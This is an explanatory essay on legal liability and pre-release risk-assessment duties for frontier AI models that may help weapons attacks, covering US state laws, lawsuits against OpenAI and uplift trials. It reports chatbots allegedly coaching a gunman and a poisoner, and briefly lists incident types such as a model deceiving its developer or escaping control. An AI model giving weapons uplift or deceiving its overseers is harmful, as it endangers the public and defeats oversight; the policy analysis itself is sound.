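# Proving that an AI model contributed to a weapons attack: duties to assess risk beforehand and liability afterwards

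## Two questions, before deployment and after an attack

Legislators may impose an assessment duty, which requires the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to examine, before releasing it, whether it could help someone carry out a weapons attack, and to report the findings. After an attack, the injured and the bereaved may ask a court to hold the developer liable, meaning legally responsible for the harm, and make it pay. Both assessment and liability are most urgent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN weapons), because one successful attack with them can kill a great many people. Both also depend on how much a model contributes to an attack, and some statutes use the phrase "materially contribute" for this. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which US state laws usually define as those trained using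 more than 10^26 computing operations.

Researchers call such help uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task that comes from using an AI model, compared with the same person without it. A model that reproduces a textbook passage for someone who already owns the textbook provides no uplift, however alarming the passage is. People can therefore disagree about how much uplift the same chatbot answers provide. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises what biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had described steps in a hypothetical attack that he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world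 harm, and experts also said that an attack would still take significant expertise. A transcript of the chatbot's answers cannot settle this dispute by itself, because uplift also depends on what the user could have found and done without the chatbot.

### The running example

The example used throughout is invented. A person with an undergraduate degree in biology consults a hosted model over four months. The model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can record how people use it. The person also reads published papers and uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. The person then carries out an attack that kills 120 people, and families of the dead sue the developer of the hosted model.

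The details are meant to make the case realistically difficult. The attacker already knew some biology before seeking help. The three sources of help may overlap, so the hosted model's best answer might also appear in a paper or in the open-weight model's output. Only the hosted model leaves a record that a court can order a company to produce.

An assessor who examines the hosted model before its release knows nothing about this attacker. The assessor has to consider everyone who could plausibly use the model and judge whether it might help any of them carry out such an attack, though most of the scenarios considered will never happen. After an attack, a court has to decide whether the model did help this particular attacker. Its evidence concerns one person and one attack, and may include four months of conversations with the model, if they are available.

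The answers to the two questions can differ. A model that would help thousands of biology graduates may have given the graduate who carried out this attack no information beyond what was in published papers. It is also possible that a model did poorly in every test of dangerous capability but solved the one problem this attacker was stuck on.

The two inquiries also require different degrees of certainty. Suppose an assessor estimates a 5 per cent chance that releasing a model will lead to an attack that kills 120 people. That is six expected deaths, and few people would object if the developer added safeguards as a result. But if a court found only a 5 per cent chance that an attack would not have happened without the model, it would have to find for the developer under the ordinary civil rule.

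### What the families must prove

The families would most likely sue in negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with harm caused by carelessness. They would have to prove five things.

The first requirement is that the developer owed the victims a duty of reasonable care. Under US tort law, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). However, courts have sometimes declined to extend it to people harmed by a third party, and there is little case law on general-purpose models.

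Breach is a failure to take the care that the law requires. The families might argue that the developer skipped tests that its competitors ran, or released the model with safeguards that any determined user could bypass. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of breach, and the violation of a safety statute as even stronger, sometimes conclusive, evidence. Claimants need not prove breach under strict liability, but it applies only to a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas.

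Factual cause usually means a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. In negligence the claimant must connect the harm to the breach as well as to the product, so the families have to show that the attack would have failed, or never begun, if the developer had taken proper care. Van der Merwe and colleagues offer a hypothetical in which a criminal uses an AI system to write a destructive computer worm. They stipulate that he could not have done it without the system, or with a system that had reasonably effective safeguards, and on those facts the developer's liability looks plausible. In the running example the families would have to prove this, and the developer can argue that the attacker could have got the same help from the papers or the open-weight model.

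Legal cause, which American lawyers often call proximate cause, limits responsibility to harms that are closely enough connected with the breach. In a weapons attack, the attacker's crime comes between the developer's breach and the deaths. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which a third party's misuse breaks the causal chain if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse, so they would find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states may divide over AI as they have over guns.

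Damage is easy to prove after 120 deaths, but without an injury there is ordinarily no negligence claim, however dangerous the conduct. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (2026) discusses whether anyone could sue over AI risk before a disaster, and its headline gives the lawyers' answer as "not so fast". A regulator, however, can enforce a duty to assess risk even when nobody has been harmed.

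In most US civil cases, the claimant must show that each element is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard to which courts attach no agreed percentage. If the evidence left a civil jury 60 per cent sure that the hosted model had made the difference, the families would win on factual cause, but a criminal jury that was only 60 per cent sure of a fact on which guilt depended would have to acquit.

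### What courts have decided so far

As of 4 December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI model helped with a CBRN attack. This is based on news coverage, which can miss a sealed or obscure case. The lack of a ruling also does not mean that nobody has tried, since an attempt may not lead to an attack or a judgment. In *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, Elgan (2026) wrote that attempts to develop biological weapons with AI were under way, and cited a misuse report that Anthropic had published the day before.

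The closest available evidence comes from conventional violence. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. Investigators sometimes recover the conversations. After the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025, US authorities found records showing that the main suspect had used an AI chat program to research explosives, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). He died in the blast, so no jury would consider what the program had contributed to his plan.

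The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, has exposed OpenAI to both the criminal and the civil standard of proof. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation a year later into possible aiding and abetting, as Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reported. The widow of one victim has sued for damages, alleging that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, told the gunman how to operate his weapon and when the campus would be busy. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given only information that anyone could find on the internet, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* (2026). This is in substance an argument about uplift. OpenAI has since also denied that it could have known of the plan or had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI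 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026). In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, as Field (2026) describes in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

A suit that James Gates filed against OpenAI in November 2026 is a closer comparison because it concerns poison, though it involves only one alleged victim, who survived. Gates alleges that his wife planned to kill him with ChatGPT's help. Prosecutors in North Carolina had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026). The California court will not retry the criminal charge, since the civil suit has a different defendant. But it could find, on the lower civil standard of proof, that a poisoning took place, even though prosecutors did not think they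 could prove one.

There are fewer rulings on causation than filings. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide to continue. The dead man's estate pleads factual cause in its standard form, alleging that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. The judge decided only that the suit could run alongside a related one in a state court, and did not decide whether the allegation was true.

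### Why legal systems use both instruments

Legislators could rely on courts alone, trusting the prospect of damages to keep developers careful, or on safety rules alone. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, is the standard comparison of the two approaches. It identifies four factors that determine which serves society better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it in full, whether that party might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

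Developers know their models far better than any agency does, which at first seems to favour liability over a duty to assess risk beforehand. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that would have to pay damages, and this works well when that party understands the risk best. The developer's advantage is less clear for weapons, because governments hold secret intelligence about who is seeking them and what those people lack. What developers know also depends on whether they are willing to look. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, at a time when society relies on them to discover those risks. If this is right, the need for developers' knowledge supports a duty to assess, which would make them investigate the risks and share what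 they find.

Defendants may be unable to pay the damages they owe, which lawyers call being judgment proof. This favours regulation over liability, and more so as the attack gets larger. Assume, for illustration, damages of $10 million for each death. Damages in the running example would then be $1.2 billion, which the richest developers could pay and a small one could not. For an attack with 100,000 deaths, they would be $1 trillion. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, once the possible damages exceed everything a company has, the possibility of even greater harm gives it no further financial reason to take care. The attacker usually won't be able to pay either, because they will be dead, in prison or without money.

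*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates that problem from the disappearing defendant, the injurer whom nobody brings to court. This is a serious worry for ordinary AI-assisted crime, since someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that a model was involved. After a mass-casualty attack, the police would search every device the attacker owned, but they might still find no trace of the open-weight model if the attacker had wiped the machine that ran it. If the families cannot prove causation, the developer escapes liability almost as completely as if it had never been identified. The risk of a disappearing defendant is therefore also a reason to favour regulation, though a weaker one than it would be for small and scattered harms.

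In Shavell's (2012) stylised model, negligence liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong. The saving is greatest for rare events, a point that *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* also makes in favour of tort law. CBRN attacks are rare, and a regulator might review dozens of models that never cause harm. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the cost of assessing them is modest compared with the harm an attack could cause.

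The case for acting before a mass-casualty attack is strong, mainly because there is a limit to what any defendant could pay. This fits the broader pattern Shavell found, that the state ought to directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Lawsuits are still useful, though. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) argues that neither regulation nor liability achieves the right level of risk alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay. Using both is generally better. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view for frontier AI. They would choose regulation if they could have only one, but would keep tort law to fill the gaps.

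There is a respectable argument against combining regulation with litigation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model a world in which courts and regulators both make mistakes about whether a precaution was worth taking. They find that it may be efficient for regulation to replace litigation entirely when an activity's benefits to society exceed the expected harm from careless firms. It is hard to say whether frontier AI meets that condition, because the harm includes unprecedented attacks whose probability nobody can estimate with much confidence.

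## One definition used for two purposes

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law requiring developers of frontier models to assess risk. Each law uses the same definition for the harms that developers must look for before release and the harms they must report afterwards. An Illinois bill that did not pass, SB 3444, would have used one definition for both assessment and a shield against lawsuits. In each case, someone has to apply a definition written for forecasting to an event that has already happened.

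The table compares six texts ("SB" stands for Senate Bill and "RAISE" for Responsible AI Safety and Education). All but SB 1047 also cover property damage of about $1 billion.

| Law and status | Causal wording | Casualty threshold | Function of the definition | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "cause or materially enable" | Mass casualties, with no number | Assessment before release; ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Attorney General |
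| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | "materially contribute" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Risk assessment; incident reports | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act as first passed, signed December 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | Safety protocols; incident reports | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | "materially contribute" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Risk assessment; incident reports | Attorney General |
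| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | "materially contribute" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Risk assessment; incident reports; yearly audits | Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 3444, not passed | "caused or materially enabled" | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | Risk assessment; shield from liability | None named; courts would have applied the shield |

### From "materially enable" to "materially contribute"

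SB 1047 would have required developers to assess before deployment whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harms, according to a legislative analysis of its successor, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It also set penalties for harm that a model had caused. These were up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, so a first penalty could have exceeded $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. In the passages of his message that the committee reproduces, he did not object to the causal test.

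Newsom then convened a working group, which advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. This is close to uplift. The committee presents SB 53's definition as a response to that advice. In the committee's example, a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can pull that information together and guide the person through making one.

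The drafters therefore had a baseline in mind, but they did not write one into the definition or specify whether the model must be a but-for cause of the attack. The law firm Akerman, discussing the same wording in Illinois, lists "materially contribute", "expert-level assistance" and "single incident" among the terms that legislators left undefined. Akerman thinks a developer would have difficulty challenging the law as too vague to enforce, because courts tolerate general language more readily in civil regulation than in criminal law. The definition's meaning will probably remain unsettled until a regulator or judge decides a case.

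In ordinary English, something can contribute to a result without enabling it, that is, without making it possible. Suppose the hosted model in the running example saved the attacker two weeks on a task that they would have finished anyway. The model plausibly contributed to the attack but did not enable it. The newer wording also requires the model to have provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon, so it is not simply broader. The statutes separately exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The definition already leaves out such harm, so the exclusion does not help divide responsibility between the hosted model and the open-weight one.

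New York started with the older phrase and then dropped it. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027. Unlike the other five texts, the original had a test for harm inflicted by an intervening human actor. Such harm counted as the result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's action was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented or mitigated the harm.

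New York appears to have dropped the test. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed the entire article of the General Business Law that contained the test and replaced it with a new one. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the new definition, which follows California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definitions in all three states as virtually identical and lists their exclusions, none of which concerns an intervening actor.

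The change matters for weapons because the feared attack nearly always involves a human attacker. Under the original test, a developer deciding whether it had an incident to report would have had to ask whether it could reasonably have prevented the attack, which is close to asking whether it was at fault. The amended law removes that question but gives no guidance on how the attacker's own choices affect the model's contribution.

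Illinois adopted the California definition almost word for word in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the main addition is yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, of large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million). Penalties follow New York's scale, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

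### Judging causation within 15 days

SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model, from building to release, "will materially contribute to" mass death, injury or property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident of one of three kinds, including one in which the model provides expert-level assistance with CBRN weapons. Before release, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of such risks and their results.

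The same term reappears in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four types of incident concern unauthorised access to a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its own developer. When a person simply uses a model to help build a weapon, only the fourth type fits, which is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The developer therefore has to decide whether its model materially contributed to the harm before it can tell whether it has such an incident to report.

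In the running example, the 120 deaths are well over the threshold. Suppose the police name the attacker, and the developer finds four months of the attacker's conversations on its servers. The developer must decide whether the model's answers amounted to expert-level assistance and whether that assistance materially contributed to the deaths. It must also apply an exclusion for information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This exclusion could cover the published papers but probably not the open-weight model's output.

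The developer knows what its own model wrote, but probably not which papers the attacker read, what the open-weight model produced or what the police found in the attacker's home. A civil court could spend years on the same causal question, hear experts for both sides and order disclosure. The developer has to answer it alone, and its answer could cost it a great deal of money.

The developer must also explain in the report why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The law allows it to amend the report as it learns more, so it can correct early mistakes. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so the families can't obtain one through an ordinary records request, though they might still get one through a lawsuit.

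The 15 days run from discovery of the critical safety incident, and an attack counts as one only if the model materially contributed to it. A developer that honestly cannot tell whether it did could argue that it has not yet discovered a reportable incident. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, handles this better. It gives developers only 72 hours, but the period starts when they learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company with damning conversations on its servers could not delay reporting until it was certain, but it would still have to form a view about causation, and in less time.

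Developers have a financial incentive not to report. California's penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty. The illustrative damages in the running example were $1.2 billion, so a company that expected its report to help the families prove causation might prefer to risk the fine. SB 53 provides some protection against this by banning retaliation against safety staff who report violations to the authorities and by letting members of the public report incidents themselves. But the Office of Emergency Services must review the developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's.

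A reporting duty triggered by use would be easier to apply. A developer would report whenever it learned that the perpetrator of a mass-casualty attack had consulted its model about the weapon, and investigators would then work out how much the model had contributed. Some reports would concern trivial help, but that seems acceptable given how rare these attacks are.

SB 53 also appears not to cover attacks that the police prevent. If the police arrest the attacker the day before the release, the weapon exists but has hurt nobody, so there is no "harm resulting from" a catastrophic risk. The separate duty to alert the authorities within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger does not obviously fill this gap, because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. The Assembly committee's analysis, however, says that developers must immediately notify law enforcement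 of a critical incident, and its example is a developer detecting that its model "helped develop a bioweapon". That example fits a broader definition better than the enacted one, and the committee notes that recent amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. A court might still read the Act to cover prevented attacks, since the Act requires courts to construe it liberally.

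### Harm that nobody foresaw

A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable, and a reportable weapons incident has to result from such a risk. Read literally, this excludes harm that arises in an unforeseeable way. Suppose the developer tested the hosted model for every kind of weapons assistance its experts could think of, and the model then helped the attacker through an ability that none of them had imagined. The developer could argue that the risk was not foreseeable, so it was not a "catastrophic risk" and the incident is not reportable.

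Whether a risk was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically one describes it. Hardly anyone could have foreseen the exact exchange that solved this attacker's problem. But California's legislators plainly foresaw that a model might help someone with a biological attack, because the findings at the start of SB 53 list biological attacks among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Courts in negligence cases often ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, rather than the precise way it happened. If they read SB 53 the same way, almost any CBRN attack with expert-level help from a model would qualify, even if the model helped in an unexpected way. This is probably the better reading, because the findings also state that incident reports let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge, and the government most needs reports about capabilities that nobody expected.

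The word "material" poses a harder problem. A developer may have identified weapons assistance as a possible risk and then, after testing, judged it too small to matter. After an attack, it could say that the risk was foreseeable but not material. SB 53 does not specify whether to judge materiality as of the release date or with hindsight. If the release date governs, a developer that wrongly found little risk could cite that assessment as a reason not to report the attack.

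Legislators could avoid both difficulties by defining a reportable incident by what happened, such as mass casualties to which a frontier model materially contributed. SB 3444 defines "critical harm" in this way, without requiring that the harm be foreseeable. It would, however, have required developers' safety protocols to describe how they test for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms.

### The liability shield in SB 3444

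Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February 2026. The bill defines critical harm as harm "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model" that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of damage to property. The harm can come from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or from conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a human did it. Developers would publish a protocol describing how they assess and mitigate the risk of critical harm. In return, they could not be held liable for critical harm that did occur.

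The protection applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published its protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by safety requirements under the European Union's AI Act, or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The publication requirements did not apply to a model that the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

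These requirements were optional, since a developer that ignored them would lose only the shield. A developer that met them would be safe from a negligence claim, so the families in the running example would have to show recklessness, not just careless testing. Recklessness usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and consciously disregarded it.

The threshold has the strange result that a developer can owe less for a deadlier attack. An attack with 99 victims falls outside the definition of critical harm, so the shield does not apply and the families can sue for negligence as usual. With 100 victims, the shield applies. At the earlier illustrative figure of $10 million per death, a careless developer could owe $990 million after 99 deaths and nothing after 100. Serious injuries also count towards the total, but the bill does not define them. The families of the dead would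 therefore have a reason to argue that fewer people were seriously hurt, and the developer would have a reason to argue that more were.

A casualty threshold makes sense in a duty to assess risk, because it directs the developer's attention to the worst outcomes, but in a liability shield it removes liability for those same outcomes. SB 3444 offered no enforceable safety duty in place of the lawsuits it removed, and the richest developers could pay damages for 100 deaths. Both facts weaken what might be the bill's best defence, which starts from Shavell's point that regulation is a better tool than liability when defendants cannot pay.

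The causal wording creates a different problem. Critical harm is defined as harm that a frontier model caused or materially enabled, so a developer that claims the shield relies on its own model having done so, which the developer would otherwise most want to deny.

The difficulty would be smaller in court than it looks. American procedure allows a defendant to plead inconsistent defences, so the developer could deny that its model made any difference and add that, if the court disagreed, the shield applied. The developer might never have to prove causation itself. If the families showed that the attack would not have happened without the model, they would also have shown that the model "caused" it, which is one of the conditions for the developer's immunity. If they failed to show this, they would normally lose anyway. To win, they would have to prove recklessness as well as causation.

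The developer would find it harder to keep both positions open outside the courtroom. If the same attack fell under California law, the developer would have 15 days to decide whether to report that its model had materially contributed. Reporting would be consistent with later claiming the shield in Illinois, but staying silent on the ground that the model had contributed nothing would be hard to reconcile with that claim.

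### OpenAI, Anthropic and the fate of the bill

OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said that its approach reduces the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). In a longer statement, quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, the company described its work with the states as a way towards a consistent safety framework that could inform a national one, with penalties for noncompliance similar to those in California and New York. SB 3444 as introduced contained no such penalties. OpenAI's arguments support uniform safety rules, but they do not show why a developer that follows the rules should also be immune from negligence claims.

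Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the bill's protection, because developers would have remained liable for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly, and for any harm below the thresholds. But it fairly describes what would happen to a negligence claim after a mass-casualty attack. Anthropic told CBS News that it wanted to work with Cunningham on changes that would pair transparency with "real accountability". It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

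Two law professors interviewed by Munis were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intention or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, where liability typically does not depend on fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

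SB 3444 never left committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's deadline several times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the last action recorded as of June. Sending a bill back does not formally kill it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate sent SB 315 back under the same rule in April 2025, then revived it 13 months later and passed it by 52 votes to 5. The House approved SB 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026, and Cunningham became a co-sponsor that week.

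OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 throughout, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). Neither Davis Wright Tremaine nor Akerman mentions any immunity for developers in its account of the bill. Lawmakers did add a clause saying that the bill creates no right for private citizens to sue. This clause is much narrower than the shield in SB 3444, because it prevents the families from suing for a violation of the Act itself but does not abolish an ordinary negligence claim.

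## What an assessment before deployment can show

The state laws do not specify a counterfactual baseline (the situation without the model), so the assessor has to choose one in advance. In a trial, researchers set the baseline by giving a control group only the internet. They give another group both the internet and the model, and set both groups the same task. The difference between the groups' success rates is an estimate of uplift.

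An assessment before deployment estimates how likely a type of user is to succeed with the model's help. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises the share of biology graduates who complete a task from 10 to 15 per cent. Nobody can tell from this which graduates succeeded because of the model, and turning such figures into a probability that the model contributed to a particular attack is a separate problem. But average uplift is the right measure for a decision about release, because that decision affects everyone who might use the model.

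The baseline can change the result of an assessment. Comparing a model with the internet alone measures what AI adds, while comparing it with models already on the market measures what one more release adds, which is usually less. If every developer used the second baseline, each could truthfully report that its own model added little, even if all the models together added a great deal. The internet-only baseline avoids this problem, but fewer and fewer attackers are limited to the internet. With that baseline, the hosted model's measured contribution in the running example would include help that the attacker could also have got from the open-weight model.

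### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They had objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request.

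The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them. The other 76 participants could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but no AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

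The main measure of success, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) and five people without (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. It came closest to a statistically significant advantage in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without models.

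This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely as the control group to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction in success of about a quarter to a success rate more than two and a half times the control group's. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance. Still,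 some benefit is likely, because for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the participants with AI reached the step than of those without it.

The trial indicates that access to mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. Because these models had already outperformed experts on some written tests of knowledge, the result is also a reason to distrust such tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it.

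The trial cannot show how much later models help. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model might make fewer such mistakes. Users may also become more skilled at getting help from models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. These steps would make a real attack harder, but a model might also help with them.

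Anthropic has since run smaller trials with a 2026 model and reports them in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document that describes its tests of the models. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates planned a chemical attack with the model's help and three planned one using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group. In another, five teams of three planned a biological attack and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. These trials produced only plans on paper, so they cannot show whether newer models help novices with the practical work that most of Hong's participants failed to complete.

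### From a test result to expected deaths

Even with a perfect trial, a developer could not tell how many deaths a model is likely to cause, because that also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and what happens if they try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a way to convert trial results into an estimate of deaths. It considers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

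Righetti begins with two hypothetical test results. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. He then multiplies six factors, once with AI's help and once without, and compares the results. The table gives his central figures for these graduates. He makes separate estimates for biologists with doctorates and for everyone else.

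| Factor | Without the AI help | With it | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the training and the money | 20 million | 20 million | High |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | Low |
| Operational factor (obtaining materials, avoiding detection, release) | 33% | 33% | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | Low |
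| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

If 1 per cent of 20 million graduates could make the virus in a laboratory, that is 200,000 people; at 11 per cent, it is 2.2 million. After applying the operational factor and adding the other two groups, Righetti estimates that the number of people capable of an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Hardly any of them would try, and he expects only one release in five to become an epidemic. The annual chance of an epidemic therefore rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

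Multiplying the central figures by hand gives higher numbers than Righetti's results (0.15 per cent of 2.5 million is 3,750), probably because his results come from simulations that draw the factors from wide ranges. His formula treats the operational factor as a success rate, but his summary table labels the same figures as the share of attackers who would be stopped. Help with planning should change this factor, but the table holds it constant and instead doubles the share of graduates who would try.

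These problems matter less than the uncertainty in the inputs. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for expected deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work. Their own estimates had a median of 8,000 deaths and a similarly wide interval. Their broad agreement with him is somewhat reassuring, though reading his analysis may have moved their estimates closer to his. No test of an AI model can measure two of the weakest inputs, which are how many people would try and how likely a release is to spread.

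Righetti was also a senior author on the laboratory trial, but its result is hard to apply to his model. Adding 10 percentage points to the control group's 6.6 per cent would multiply it by about 2.5, and the trial's margin of error for the core tasks is barely wide enough to include that increase. Adding 10 points to his own starting figure of 1 per cent would multiply it by 11, which the trial makes look very unlikely for mid-2025 models. An assessor who applies the trial's result as a percentage-point increase will therefore be much more worried than one who applies it as a ratio, and the trial alone does not show which is right.

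Speed may matter as much as final success. Righetti estimates that only about a third of people who put a month into such a project would continue for three months, and about 8 per cent for a year. A model could therefore raise the number of successful attackers by helping people finish before they would have given up. In the trial, people with AI models grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

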